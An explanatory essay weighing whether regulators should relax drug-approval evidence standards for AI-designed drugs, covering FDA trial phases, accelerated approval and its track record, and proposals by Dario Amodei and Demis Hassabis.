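# Should Evidence Standards Be Relaxed for Products Designed by Powerful AI?

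## What regulators ask for before a drug is sold

Suppose an AI company has developed a drug for a serious disease. It used its model to choose the biological target and design the molecule, and the model predicts with high confidence that the drug will work. The company has given the drug to 150 patients, most of whom improved. A full trial would take 2,000 patients and three more years, so the company asks the regulator for permission to sell the drug without one. What should the regulator require?

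Regulators have long held ordinary drugs to an evidence standard, which is the kind and amount of proof a product must have before its maker may sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies that standard separately to each indication, meaning each use of a drug for a named disease and group of patients. Some leaders of AI companies expect many applications for AI-designed drugs and want regulators to require less proof. Whether regulators should agree depends on the purpose of the current requirements and on what happened when regulators loosened them before.

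### From the first human test to approval

Drugs that pass laboratory and animal tests go through three phases of testing in people. The trial sizes and lengths below come from the FDA's introductory guide, *Step 3*. The last column comes from an analysis of 9,704 development programmes between 2011 and 2020, cited in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025).

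| Phase | Main purpose | Participants | Length | Share that moved on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months | 52% |
| 2 | Look for signs of an effect; learn more about side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 29% |
| 3 | Show whether the drug benefits patients; catch rarer side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 58% |

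Of the drugs whose makers then applied for approval, 91% were approved. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall approval rate of 7.9% for drugs entering phase 1. Other counts range from 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, to 14.3%, the average that Schuhmacher and colleagues found at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022. The usual round figure is one in ten. Companies also abandon some candidates because they seem unlikely to earn back their cost, so not every drug that drops out is ineffective.

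The company in the example is at the end of phase 2. The FDA describes trials of that size as too small to show whether a drug will help. Of the drugs that looked promising enough to enter phase 3, about four in ten did not advance beyond it. A regulator that let every drug go on sale after phase 2 would therefore let through many that a phase 3 trial would have stopped. The company has to argue that its drugs are more likely to succeed than those earlier drugs were.

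### Why trials are randomised and controlled

Most of the 150 patients improved, but some might have improved without the drug. US regulations require a trial to separate the drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". The FDA quotes this passage in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies.

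A controlled trial compares patients on the drug with similar patients who get a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers assign patients to the two groups at random, which is called randomisation, so the groups tend to be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Where possible, researchers also keep patients and doctors from knowing who has received the drug, which is called blinding. Without blinding, a patient who knows he is on the new drug may try harder on a walking test, making the drug seem more effective than it is.

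The FDA does not always require this design. It can accept a comparison with earlier patients, or with the well-documented course of a disease, if that course is predictable and the drug's effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. If AI fulfills the more ambitious claims made for it and designs drugs that work far better than today's, fewer patients will be needed to prove that they work, even under current rules.

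However, a large benefit does not make rare harms show up any sooner. If a side effect affects one patient in 500, a group of 150 treated patients will include no cases about three times in four. With 1,000 treated patients, the chance of missing it falls to about one in seven, so the FDA sometimes wants a larger or longer trial even when a small one has shown whether the drug works.

### "Substantial evidence" since 1962

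Until 1962, American drug makers had to show only that a new drug was safe, not that it worked. Congress then required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, on which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label. Before approving a drug, the FDA must also find that its benefits outweigh its risks, and a riskier drug needs a larger and more certain benefit.

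For decades the FDA usually took "substantial evidence" to mean two successful trials, as a guard against chance, according to Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals*. By convention, statisticians set the bar for success so that a drug that does nothing has a 1 in 40 chance of clearing it by luck, which falls to 1 in 1,600 for clearing it in two independent trials. A second trial with a different design also protects against flaws that the first trial's designers missed.

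Since 1997 the law has let the FDA accept a single trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as earlier trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. The trial that an approval is mainly based on is called the pivotal trial, with or without confirmatory evidence.

### Clinical and surrogate endpoints

A clinical endpoint is an outcome that directly shows how patients feel, function or survive. In osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, fractures are the most important clinical endpoint. A surrogate endpoint, such as bone density on a scan, is an earlier measure that researchers use to predict a clinical endpoint.

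Osteoporosis also shows why companies want surrogates. Fractures are infrequent even among high-risk patients, so a phase 3 trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. These figures are from Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), which argues that better drug design won't turn trials into a formality. Thanks to an unusually good rat model, phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. However sure a company is that its drug prevents fractures, it must wait for enough fractures to happen. Teslo's argument holds as long as the regulator insists on seeing the clinical outcome, but a company confident in its model would dispute that requirement.

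Surrogates differ in how well researchers have tested them. Many kinds of drug that lower blood pressure have also reduced strokes, so the FDA accepts lower blood pressure as a basis for ordinary approval. Other measures are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and these can support accelerated approval. Many more have too little data to support either kind of approval.

### Accelerated approval, step by step

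Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint and prove the benefit afterwards. The FDA describes the procedure in *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), which is also a draft. A drug for an advanced cancer would go through it as follows.

The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and the drug must offer something that existing treatments do not. The company proposes a surrogate, here tumour shrinkage, which a trial can measure much sooner than a difference in survival. It must persuade the FDA, using the biology of the disease and normally patient data, that shrinkage is reasonably likely to predict a longer or better life. Showing that the drug does something in the body is not enough. The company then runs its trial. The law still requires substantial evidence, but only that the drug shrinks tumours.

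If the FDA approves the drug, doctors can prescribe it, and its label must describe the uncertainty about its benefit. The company must also run a confirmatory trial, normally with a clinical endpoint such as overall survival, which is how long patients live after starting treatment, regardless of the cause of death. The FDA must set the conditions for this trial by the day of approval, and since a 2022 reform it can require the trial to be under way by then. Companies developing cancer drugs often run the trial in patients at an earlier stage of the same disease, because people who can get a drug on prescription have little reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it.

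When the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA releases the company from the requirement and converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. When the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it with due diligence, the FDA may withdraw the approval through an expedited procedure. The drug can stay on sale until the agency or the company acts.

Accelerated approval grew out of the HIV epidemic. In the 1980s patients and advocates demanded that the FDA reconsider how it approved drugs for incurable, fatal diseases, according to the biotechnology trade association BIO (2022). The agency later approved two HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, because they raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In December 1992 it made this practice a general rule in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992).

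The rule had critics from the start. One wrote to the FDA that it would let "belief rather than evidence" decide whether a drug works. Another argued that early access to promising drugs is not the same as early access to effective ones. The FDA answered that it had not lowered the standard, since companies would still need well-controlled trials, and that it did not expect large numbers of ineffective drugs to reach the market. It conceded that relying on a surrogate almost always adds some uncertainty. This uncertainty remains even if a trial proves beyond doubt that a drug raises a cell count, because patients may not live longer as a result.

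Other countries have similar schemes, known generally as conditional approval. The European Union's version, introduced in 2006, must be renewed every year until the company has supplied the missing data, whereas an American accelerated approval has no end date. Japan's version, created in 2014 for cell therapies and other regenerative products, lets a company sell a product for up to seven years once it has shown that the product is safe and probably works. The company must then apply again or stop selling it.

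### Three meanings of "fast-tracking"

People use "fast-tracking" for changes that have little in common. The FDA lists both accelerated approval and priority review as expedited programmes, but only accelerated approval changes what a company must prove before it sells a drug.

Priority review requires the same evidence as standard review, but the FDA aims to reach a decision in about six months instead of ten. As long as reviewers have enough time to work properly, no more ineffective drugs should be approved. The time saved is small compared with the years that the trials took.

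Accelerated and conditional approval let a company sell a drug now, but it must supply further evidence later. More ineffective drugs will reach patients as a result, and how long they stay on the market depends on whether the company completes the confirmatory trial and whether the regulator acts on the result. A drug can get both early approval and a fast review. Zalcitabine was approved on a surrogate endpoint, and its review took only eight months, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA's 26 New Molecular Entity Approvals in 1992*.

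A regulator can also lower its evidence requirements permanently, so that the company never has to provide the missing proof. The clearest current example is the FDA's move from two pivotal trials to one. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that a single trial with confirmatory evidence would become the norm. The agency followed with the June draft guidance, which was still a draft in mid-August. Confirmatory evidence differs from a confirmatory trial because the company submits it to win approval and does not have to run another trial afterwards.

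The change partly formalizes what the FDA already does. BioPharma Dive notes that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one pivotal trial. A single trial isn't always weak evidence, since the FDA generally expects it to be highly persuasive or backed by strong confirmatory evidence from related trials. But in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Patricia Zettler, a specialist in FDA law, said critics already thought the agency approved drugs on one trial too often, and that this harmed patients and innovation.

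In a passage of the draft that matters especially for AI-designed drugs, the FDA writes that the statistical bar for a single trial should depend on the prior probability that the drug works, meaning its chances as judged before the trial. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), takes this to mean that the bar can be raised or lowered, and that it would be lower where earlier knowledge gives good reason for confidence. The agency itself spells out only the case for a higher bar, writing that the usual one may be too low where scientists do not understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well. It ties a lower bar mainly to how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have other treatments. A computer model's prediction is not among its examples of confirmatory evidence, though the list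 is open.

The company in the example has asked to sell its drug after a small trial and has not said whether it would run the large one. If it offers to run the large trial after approval, it is asking for something close to accelerated approval, and regulators can use more than thirty years of experience with that pathway to judge the request. If it does not, the model's prediction permanently replaces a phase 3 trial, and nobody is required to check whether the prediction was right.

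## What has been proposed for AI-designed drugs

The two best-known proposals come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Both expect AI to make drugs more predictable, and both want regulators to drop steps that a good enough model makes unnecessary. Unlike the company in the example, neither asks outright for permission to sell a drug based only on a model's prediction. They differ mainly in how soon they want the change and how much of the approval process it would affect.

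### Amodei's case against pessimistic assumptions

One of the five parts of Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) deals with technologies that AI will speed up, with medicine as the example. Amodei expects AI to lead to many more drug candidates reaching regulators, with larger effects and fewer side effects than today's drugs. Some would be the first successful treatments for their diseases, and some would be entirely new kinds of therapy.

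Amodei sees two problems for regulators in this forecast. The first is that agencies built for a slower pace will develop backlogs. The second is that their testing requirements rest on pessimistic assumptions. Regulators demand many stages of testing because drug candidates often fail, and often have serious safety problems even when they work. A candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European system, partly, he argues, because of these assumptions. If AI makes drugs safer and more predictable, the assumptions will no longer hold.

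These problems call for different remedies. A surge in applications is a reason to hire more reviewers or give them better tools, so they can decide faster on the same evidence. It doesn't justify asking for less evidence, because if the usual share of drugs fail, more applications will include more failures.

The argument from pessimism bears on the evidence standard. Regulators' assumptions match the record so far, in which about one in ten drugs that enter human testing wins approval. If AI-designed drugs succeeded far more often, a regulator that kept the old assumptions would require more proof than it needed. But Amodei is making a forecast, and his call for bolder reform begins "If my predictions about AI are correct".

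### Six methods, and one larger request

Amodei first asks regulators to decide now what it would take for them to accept AI simulation or analysis in place of slow experiments. They could then adopt each method as soon as it works. He lists six areas where this could apply.

| Method | What it could replace | Effect on the proof of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling how the body handles a drug and how the drug acts on the body | Some early measurements in people | None |
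| Predicting toxicity | Animal tests in several species | None |
| Selecting doses more accurately | Trials that cover a wide range of doses | None, if the dose is right |
| Validating biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's action) in large datasets | Some separate studies of each biomarker | May change what a trial measures |
| Synthetic control arms, built from data on patients outside the trial | Some of the patients in the comparison group | Changes what the drug is compared with |
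| Developing surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and diseases that destroy nerve cells | The wait for a clinical endpoint | Changes what the drug must show |

The first three methods would permanently remove tests that companies now run, but companies use those tests mostly to check that a drug is safe enough to try in people and to find the right dose. Even if all three worked perfectly, the company in the example would finish phase 2 sooner but still have to run a trial of 2,000 patients.

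Surrogate endpoints matter much more. A new surrogate could allow accelerated approval. If it were well enough tested to support ordinary approval, the company might never have to show that patients live longer or feel better. Amodei singles out ageing and neurodegeneration, where clinical endpoints can take many years to appear. Surrogates would save the most time there, but it would also take longest to discover that one didn't predict a benefit to patients.

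He goes further in his second request, asking agencies to consider "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval". He expects many treatments that "work really well out of the blue", and he wants regulators to take them seriously instead of adopting "a posture of excessive skepticism". He does not say which drugs would qualify, what results would be enough, or whether the company would still have to run a confirmatory trial. Because he names accelerated approval, he probably means that companies would pass an easier initial test than the present one, start selling the drug, and prove its benefit afterwards.

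It is hard to see which drugs need such a mechanism. Drugs that work extremely well in patients already have a faster route. As Amodei himself points out, large effects allow smaller trials and can qualify a drug for accelerated approval under existing rules. Other drugs have benefits that appear slowly, however large they are. Makers of osteoporosis drugs, for example, must wait for fractures. Better surrogates would help with those, and surrogates are already on his list. The remaining drugs are ones that a model expects to work well but that have not yet shown it in patients, and a mechanism that let those through would rely on the model's prediction.

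Amodei says he does not want reforms that lead to "a crop of snake-oil drugs or widespread safety incidents". He does not explain how a regulator using the more radical mechanism would tell a snake-oil drug from a real one.

His company also stands to gain, because its drug-design tools are worth more if the resulting drugs reach patients sooner. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, published in August 2026, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the pharmaceutical scientist Sarfaraz Niazi note that Anthropic had recently unveiled a model with tools meant to help researchers design drugs ten times faster. That interest does not make the argument wrong, but regulators would need to check the forecast it depends on against results from other sources.

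In the same essay, Amodei supports regulating AI itself, with independent experts testing the most powerful models before release and governments able to block the dangerous ones. He treats drugs differently because he thinks AI poses dangers that nobody has experience handling, whereas with drugs he worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss a serious risk.

### Hassabis would wait for a track record

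Hassabis made his proposal in an interview on the 20VC podcast, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, released on 7 April 2026. The host, Harry Stebbings, whose mother has multiple sclerosis, asked how to shorten the decade of trials before a new drug could help her.

Hassabis said that Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that DeepMind spun out, would first build a complete system for designing drugs, which he expected to take five to ten years. The "real revolution", he said, would come once a number of AI drugs had gone through the whole approval process. Regulators could then back-test the models by comparing their predictions with the trial results. After "maybe 10 further years", regulators might trust the predictions enough to skip some steps. Together, these estimates put the change in the 2040s.

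Accounts of the interview differ on how many drugs he had in mind. Versolexis's transcript has "a few dozen or so", while the news outlet Hvylya quotes him as saying "a few - maybe a dozen or so". The difference would matter for a rule based on the remark, but neither number means much without a count of the AI drugs that failed.

The steps he would drop are modest. He mentioned animal testing and said that researchers might raise doses more quickly in early trials. He also thought AI could help trials by simulating parts of human metabolism and matching patients to drugs that suit their genes. He did not suggest dropping the phase 3 trial, so his proposal would keep the current proof of benefit and change only the earlier work. These changes overlap with the first three methods on Amodei's list.

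Hassabis also has a commercial interest, through Isomorphic Labs, but his proposal protects regulators against it better than Amodei's larger request does. AI-designed drugs would first have to pass the existing tests, and regulators could use the results to judge whether to trust the models. The drawback is that if the models turn out to be as good as he hopes, patients will have waited years for unnecessary steps.

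### How the FDA judges an AI model

The FDA has already drafted the kind of standard that Amodei asks for. Its January 2025 draft guidance covers how drug companies can use AI to support the agency's decisions, and sets out seven steps for deciding whether a model is credible enough for a stated use.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug causes a life-threatening reaction in some people. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after the dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home.

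1. The company states the question the model will help to answer: which participants can safely go without hospital monitoring?
2. It defines the model's "context of use", meaning what the model does and whether other evidence will count as well. Here the model alone decides who goes home.
3. It rates the risk of relying on the model. The rating depends on how much weight the model's output carries and how much harm a wrong decision could do. In this case both are high.
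4. It writes a plan for testing the model, covering the data used to build it, the separate data used to check it and the measures of accuracy. A riskier use needs a stricter plan, and the FDA encourages companies to discuss the plan with it early.
5. It carries out the plan.
6. It reports the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. It judges whether the model is good enough for that use. If the company or the FDA finds that it is not, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model or give up that use.

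The draft does not cover the use of AI in drug discovery. A company needs no credibility assessment for a model that only designed a molecule, because the molecule itself will be tested in the laboratory and in trials. The company in the example, however, wants its model's prediction to count as evidence that the drug works, in place of a phase 3 trial. By the logic of the third step, this is about the riskiest use possible, because much of the decision would rest on the prediction and a mistake would put an ineffective or harmful drug on sale. The company would need very strong evidence that its model's past predictions had come true in patients.

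The FDA had not finalised the guidance by April 2026, when its notice *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026) still referred to the document as a draft. Even final guidance would only describe the agency's current thinking, so a company could propose another way of showing that its model is reliable.

### Two ways to win approval with fewer trials

The FDA has relaxed its requirements furthest for treatments made for one patient or a few. The model case is KJ Muldoon, an infant in Philadelphia who in 2025 received a gene-editing treatment designed to correct his own mutation. No company could run a randomised trial of it, because almost nobody else has the same mutation. Prasad and Makary described an alternative, the plausible-mechanism route, in November 2025, and the FDA set it out in draft guidance in February 2026.

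The route is open only where scientists know the specific biological fault that causes the disease and the treatment acts on or close to that fault. Doctors must also know how the disease progresses without treatment. The company must confirm that the treatment reached its target, for instance that it edited the gene, and that patients improved. As with accelerated approval, the company must keep collecting data after approval, in this case on whether the benefit lasts and whether unexpected harms appear, but nobody expects it to supply a large randomised trial later.

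This is the closest the agency has come to accepting biological understanding in place of a large trial. Companies with AI-designed drugs may well cite it as a precedent, but it would help few of them. The evidence about the mechanism comes partly from measurements in the treated patient, whereas an AI model's prediction is made before anyone has taken the drug. And in most common diseases, including Alzheimer's, scientists cannot identify a single fault and show that they have corrected it.

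The single-trial default, the permanent reduction that Prasad and Makary announced in February 2026, covers many more drugs. It applies regardless of how a company designed its drug, so a company with an AI-designed drug, like any other, could run one large trial where it might have needed two. The policy doesn't help a company that wants to avoid large trials altogether.

### The disputed pilot

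A third FDA initiative has caused confusion because its name suggests a special route for AI-designed drugs. The software vendor IntuitionLabs reported in *FDA Accelerated AI Pathway Pilot* (1 May 2026) that the FDA had chosen ten companies with AI-designed drugs, including Insilico and Recursion, for an expedited review before phase 1.

The FDA's docket, FDA-2026-N-4390, contradicts this. On 29 April, two days before that report's date, the agency was describing the pilot as "proposed" and asking the public what criteria it should use to select participants. In late May it extended the comment deadline to 29 June. Neither notice names a participant. According to its April press release, the FDA planned to publish the selection criteria in July and choose participants in August, so nobody could have been selected by 1 May. IntuitionLabs says elsewhere in the report that the agency was aiming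 to choose about ten participants by summer.

The press release does name two drug companies, AstraZeneca and Amgen, which may have added to the confusion. Each had begun a cancer trial to test whether the FDA could receive safety signals and results while the trial was still running. These demonstrations came before the pilot. *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, Schell's 3 November rundown of federal initiatives, lists both trials and the request for comments in its entry on the programme, but names no companies selected for the pilot.

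Through the pilot, the FDA wants to learn whether AI can help run early trials, for example by finding suitable patients, adjusting doses, spotting side effects sooner and deciding whether a drug should move from phase 1 to phase 2. The notice gives no preference to AI-designed drugs, and a company could apply with a drug discovered in the ordinary way. The agency says it will keep its "rigorous scientific and regulatory standards". If the pilot succeeds, companies may finish early trials faster, but they will have to prove just as much before selling a drug.

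Drug companies were unsure what the pilot was for. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* that almost 240 organisations and individuals commented on it. The trade association BIO could not tell whether the FDA mainly wanted to receive trial data in real time or to promote AI tools. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked what regulatory gap the pilot was meant to close, and doubted that the proposed three to six months was long enough to learn much. PhRMA, which represents large drug makers, wanted the FDA to test any AI tools of its own as carefully as the industry's.

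In the notice, the FDA also asks how it could measure whether better early decisions lead to fewer failures in late-stage trials. The answer could matter well beyond the pilot, because it would help show whether AI is making drugs more predictable, which Amodei assumes and Hassabis wants to see demonstrated.

### After the change of leadership

Makary stepped down as FDA commissioner in May 2026, and the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, also left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that the departures had left people outside the agency unsure who was directing its AI work. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said that AI remained a top priority.

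The single-trial policy has so far outlasted Makary, and the draft guidance that puts it into practice came out in June, after he had left. The newer initiatives mostly concern how quickly drugs reach phase 1, their first human test, and starting that phase earlier doesn't change the later requirements. On 15 September the FDA announced the final design of a pilot to expedite investigational new drug applications, which companies must file before they test a drug in people. The pilot will pair drug makers with research institutions, according to *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026). Diamantas was still promoting it in November, when he told a meeting of cancer researchers that there was significant interest, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

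A larger change may come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA. At the end of September it began an experimental project to cut the time and cost of trials, according to *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026). *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the department is considering ending the traditional system of phases and is offering money to teams with new ideas. Abolishing the phases need not weaken the evidence, because a single continuous trial could begin with a few patients, grow as results came in and still compare the drug with a placebo in thousands of people. The evidence would be weaker if companies could stop and apply for approval at the point where phase 2 now ends.

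### Matching each requirement to an uncertainty

Epstein and Niazi accept that some current requirements are wasteful, but they oppose using faster discovery to justify weaker proof. They propose that regulators name the uncertainty that each major requirement is meant to resolve. Regulators would accept a validated model, laboratory data, patient records or a smaller study if it could resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial in people if nothing else could.

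Their example of a requirement that fails this test is the patient trial for biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological medicines. Earlier trials have shown that the original medicine works, so the main uncertainty is whether the copy is close enough to behave the same way. Modern laboratory methods can compare the two in great detail, and another trial in patients may add little. Niazi, who develops biological drugs, has long argued for dropping such trials, and according to the paper, the FDA has increasingly come to agree.

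At the other extreme they put a hypothetical Alzheimer's drug whose mechanism may look convincing in a model, though nobody has shown in humans that acting on its target changes the course of the disease. For such a drug, they write, "no algorithm's confidence can substitute for a real trial". AI could design a compound that hits the target perfectly and has no side effects, and patients could still decline at the same rate because the target was the wrong one.

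The comparison shows a gap in Amodei's argument, which treats AI-designed drugs as a group whose chances will improve. Drugs can fail for different reasons, and AI may fix some of these problems long before others. Fewer failures from toxicity would justify fewer animal tests, but not a smaller trial of whether a drug slows dementia. Amodei mentions that AI may also improve understanding of the underlying biology, and if models learned to pick the right targets reliably, the argument for lighter trials would be much stronger. Regulators would still need to see evidence of this in patients first, as Hassabis proposes.

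Epstein and Niazi add conditions for any model a company uses to support an approval. The company should test the model against real patients' outcomes, since agreement with other models proves little. Reviewers should be able to see its training data, its assumptions and the ways it can fail. Monitoring should continue once the drug is on sale. These conditions fit well with the FDA's seven steps. A company could meet them much sooner for a narrow use, such as choosing a dose, than for predicting that a new drug will help patients.

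Under this test, the requirements for the company in the example depend heavily on its drug's target. If approved drugs already act on that target and help patients with the same disease, the regulator mainly needs to know whether the new molecule acts on it as well as they do, at what dose and with what side effects. A smaller trial might establish much of that. If the target is new, most of the uncertainty about benefit remains after the drug has been tested in 150 patients, and the company's confidence in its model does little to reduce it.

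The test leaves open how much uncertainty a regulator should tolerate, and whether patients with a fatal disease should have to wait for a trial to resolve it. Two people could agree that only a randomised trial will show whether a drug works and still disagree about whether to sell it before the trial is finished. The FDA has allowed such sales under accelerated approval since 1992, on condition that the trial follows.

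## What accelerated approval delivered in the United States

The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021 (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). Some of those drugs changed the course of a disease. With imatinib, for example, many patients live for years with chronic myeloid leukaemia, which was once usually fatal. Other drugs did nothing for the people who took them, and a few did harm. Anyone who wants a similar pathway for AI-designed drugs needs to know how often this one succeeded. Published success rates range from 30% to 77%, mainly because researchers define success differently.

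More than 80% of recent accelerated approvals went to cancer drugs, so most of the evidence comes from cancer. Cancer trials rely on two main surrogates. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Progression-free survival is how long patients live without their cancer growing or spreading.

### Conversion without proof of benefit

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. They chose those years so that every company had had more than five years to finish its confirmatory trial. By mid-2023, the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 approvals (63%) to regular ones. Another 10 indications (22%) had been removed from the drugs' labels, and 7 (15%) were still awaiting a decision.

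Liu and colleagues then checked whether the confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. They found such evidence for only 20 of the 46 indications (43%). Of these, 7 had gains in both survival and quality of life, 7 in survival alone and 6 in quality of life alone, according to Hayes (2024), in *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty about cancer drugs' benefits*. The FDA converted another nine indications without either kind of evidence, which brought the share converted to 63%.

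The FDA can do this because it does not require longer survival for conversion. Liu and colleagues examined 48 conversions among the cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2023. The agency relied on overall survival for 19 of them, progression-free survival for 21 and tumour response for 7. It granted the remaining one despite a negative confirmatory trial. A drug can therefore receive both accelerated and regular approval because it shrinks tumours. Conversions based on response rates have also become more common. Hayes reports that they made up none of the 28 conversions up to 2020, compared with 7 of the 19 from 2021 to 2023.

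Cliff, the study's senior author, says that after accelerated approval is converted to regular approval, the FDA finds it harder to get further trials finished and to take the drug off the market (American Association for Cancer Research press release, *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit*, 2024).

Conversion to regular approval also doesn't always confirm that a drug helped the patients who first received it. In 30 of the 48 cases, the regular approval covered a different use from the accelerated one. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* explains that the new use was most often for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. A trial showing that the drug helps those patients does not prove that it helped the sicker patients who received it first, and a failed trial in the new group does not prove that the first group gained nothing.

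*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covered 167 cancer indications approved from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval, 31 (19%) had lost approval, and 34 (20%) were pending. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined whether randomised trials had shown longer survival for 90 indications approved from 2012 to 2020.

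| Study | Indications counted | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | The 133 with a final outcome | Conversion | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues | All 46 | Conversion | 63% |
| Tibau and colleagues | All 167 | Conversion | 61% |
| Liu and colleagues | The 39 with trial results | Longer survival or better quality of life | 51% |
| Liu and colleagues | All 46 | Longer survival or better quality of life | 43% |
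| Naci and colleagues | All 90 | Longer survival | 30% |

Pending cases explain part of the spread. Including them in the total treats them as failures for now, although some of those drugs will probably turn out to work. The choice of measure matters more, since the three conversion rates are fairly close together and all are well above the rates for proven benefit.

One measure that falls in between is the European Society for Medical Oncology's scale, which grades a drug on survival, delayed progression, side effects and quality of life together. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied it to the confirmatory trials behind the 102 conversions in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. Only 34 of those trials had shown a survival gain, but of the 98 that could be graded on the scale, 46 showed a high benefit, 29 an intermediate one and 23 a low one.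 If the study's 30 withdrawn indications also count as low, about 59% of the resolved cases brought at least an intermediate benefit. A regulator who accepts a long enough delay in a cancer's growth as a benefit in itself will find that figure fairer than the 43%.

The share of conversions with survival gains also depends on when researchers look. Naci and colleagues found gains for 25 of 51 conversions, about half, while Tibau and colleagues found them for a third. Naci's team studied more recent drugs and used the latest trial results, whereas Tibau's used the FDA's labels. Some gains probably emerged only after the FDA's decision.

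### What predicted withdrawal

The case for requiring less evidence for promising drugs depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which drugs are promising. Tibau and colleagues tested this by comparing what the FDA knew at the time of accelerated approval about the 102 indications it later converted to regular approval with what it knew about the 31 that were withdrawn.

The typical drug in their sample resembled the one in the example. Half the pivotal trials had 130 patients or fewer, and 68% had no comparison group. The main endpoint was the response rate in 84% of the trials.

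Three features stood out: Breakthrough Therapy designation, genome targeting, and a low score on the European benefit scale in the pivotal trial. Since 2012, the FDA has offered Breakthrough Therapy designation to drugs for serious diseases when early results in patients suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. A drug is genome-targeted if doctors use a genetic test to select the patients whose tumours it should work against.

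Tibau and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of withdrawal are the number of withdrawn indications divided by the number of converted ones. Genome-targeted drugs had 4 withdrawals and 37 conversions, or odds of 0.11. All other drugs had 27 withdrawals and 65 conversions, or odds of 0.42. The odds ratio is 0.11 divided by 0.42, or 0.26, so the odds of withdrawal were about a quarter as high for genome-targeted drugs.

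| Feature at the time of accelerated approval | Withdrawal rate with it | Withdrawal rate without it | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Therapy designation | 20% | 41% | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.75) |
| Genome-targeted drug | 10% | 29% | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.80) |
| Low measured benefit | 28% | 11% | 4.63 (1.50 to 14.33) |

The withdrawal rates are approximate and come from comparing the counts in the two papers by Tibau's team. The odds ratios adjust for other features of the drugs and trials, so they do not always match the raw rates. The adjusted odds of withdrawal were again about a quarter as high for drugs with the designation as for those without it, and more than four and a half times as high for drugs with a low benefit score as for other drugs.

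These differences are large, but the estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 31 withdrawals. A Breakthrough designation could reduce the odds of withdrawal by anywhere from 25% to 90%. Tibau and colleagues found no feature that reliably predicted the outcome among approvals from 1992 to 2012, when only six indications were withdrawn.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other organisations about what predicts success. Interviewees considered a big effect on the surrogate a good sign. The bad signs they named included a small effect and a company's use of the pathway as a "salvage option" after its drug had failed to earn regular approval.

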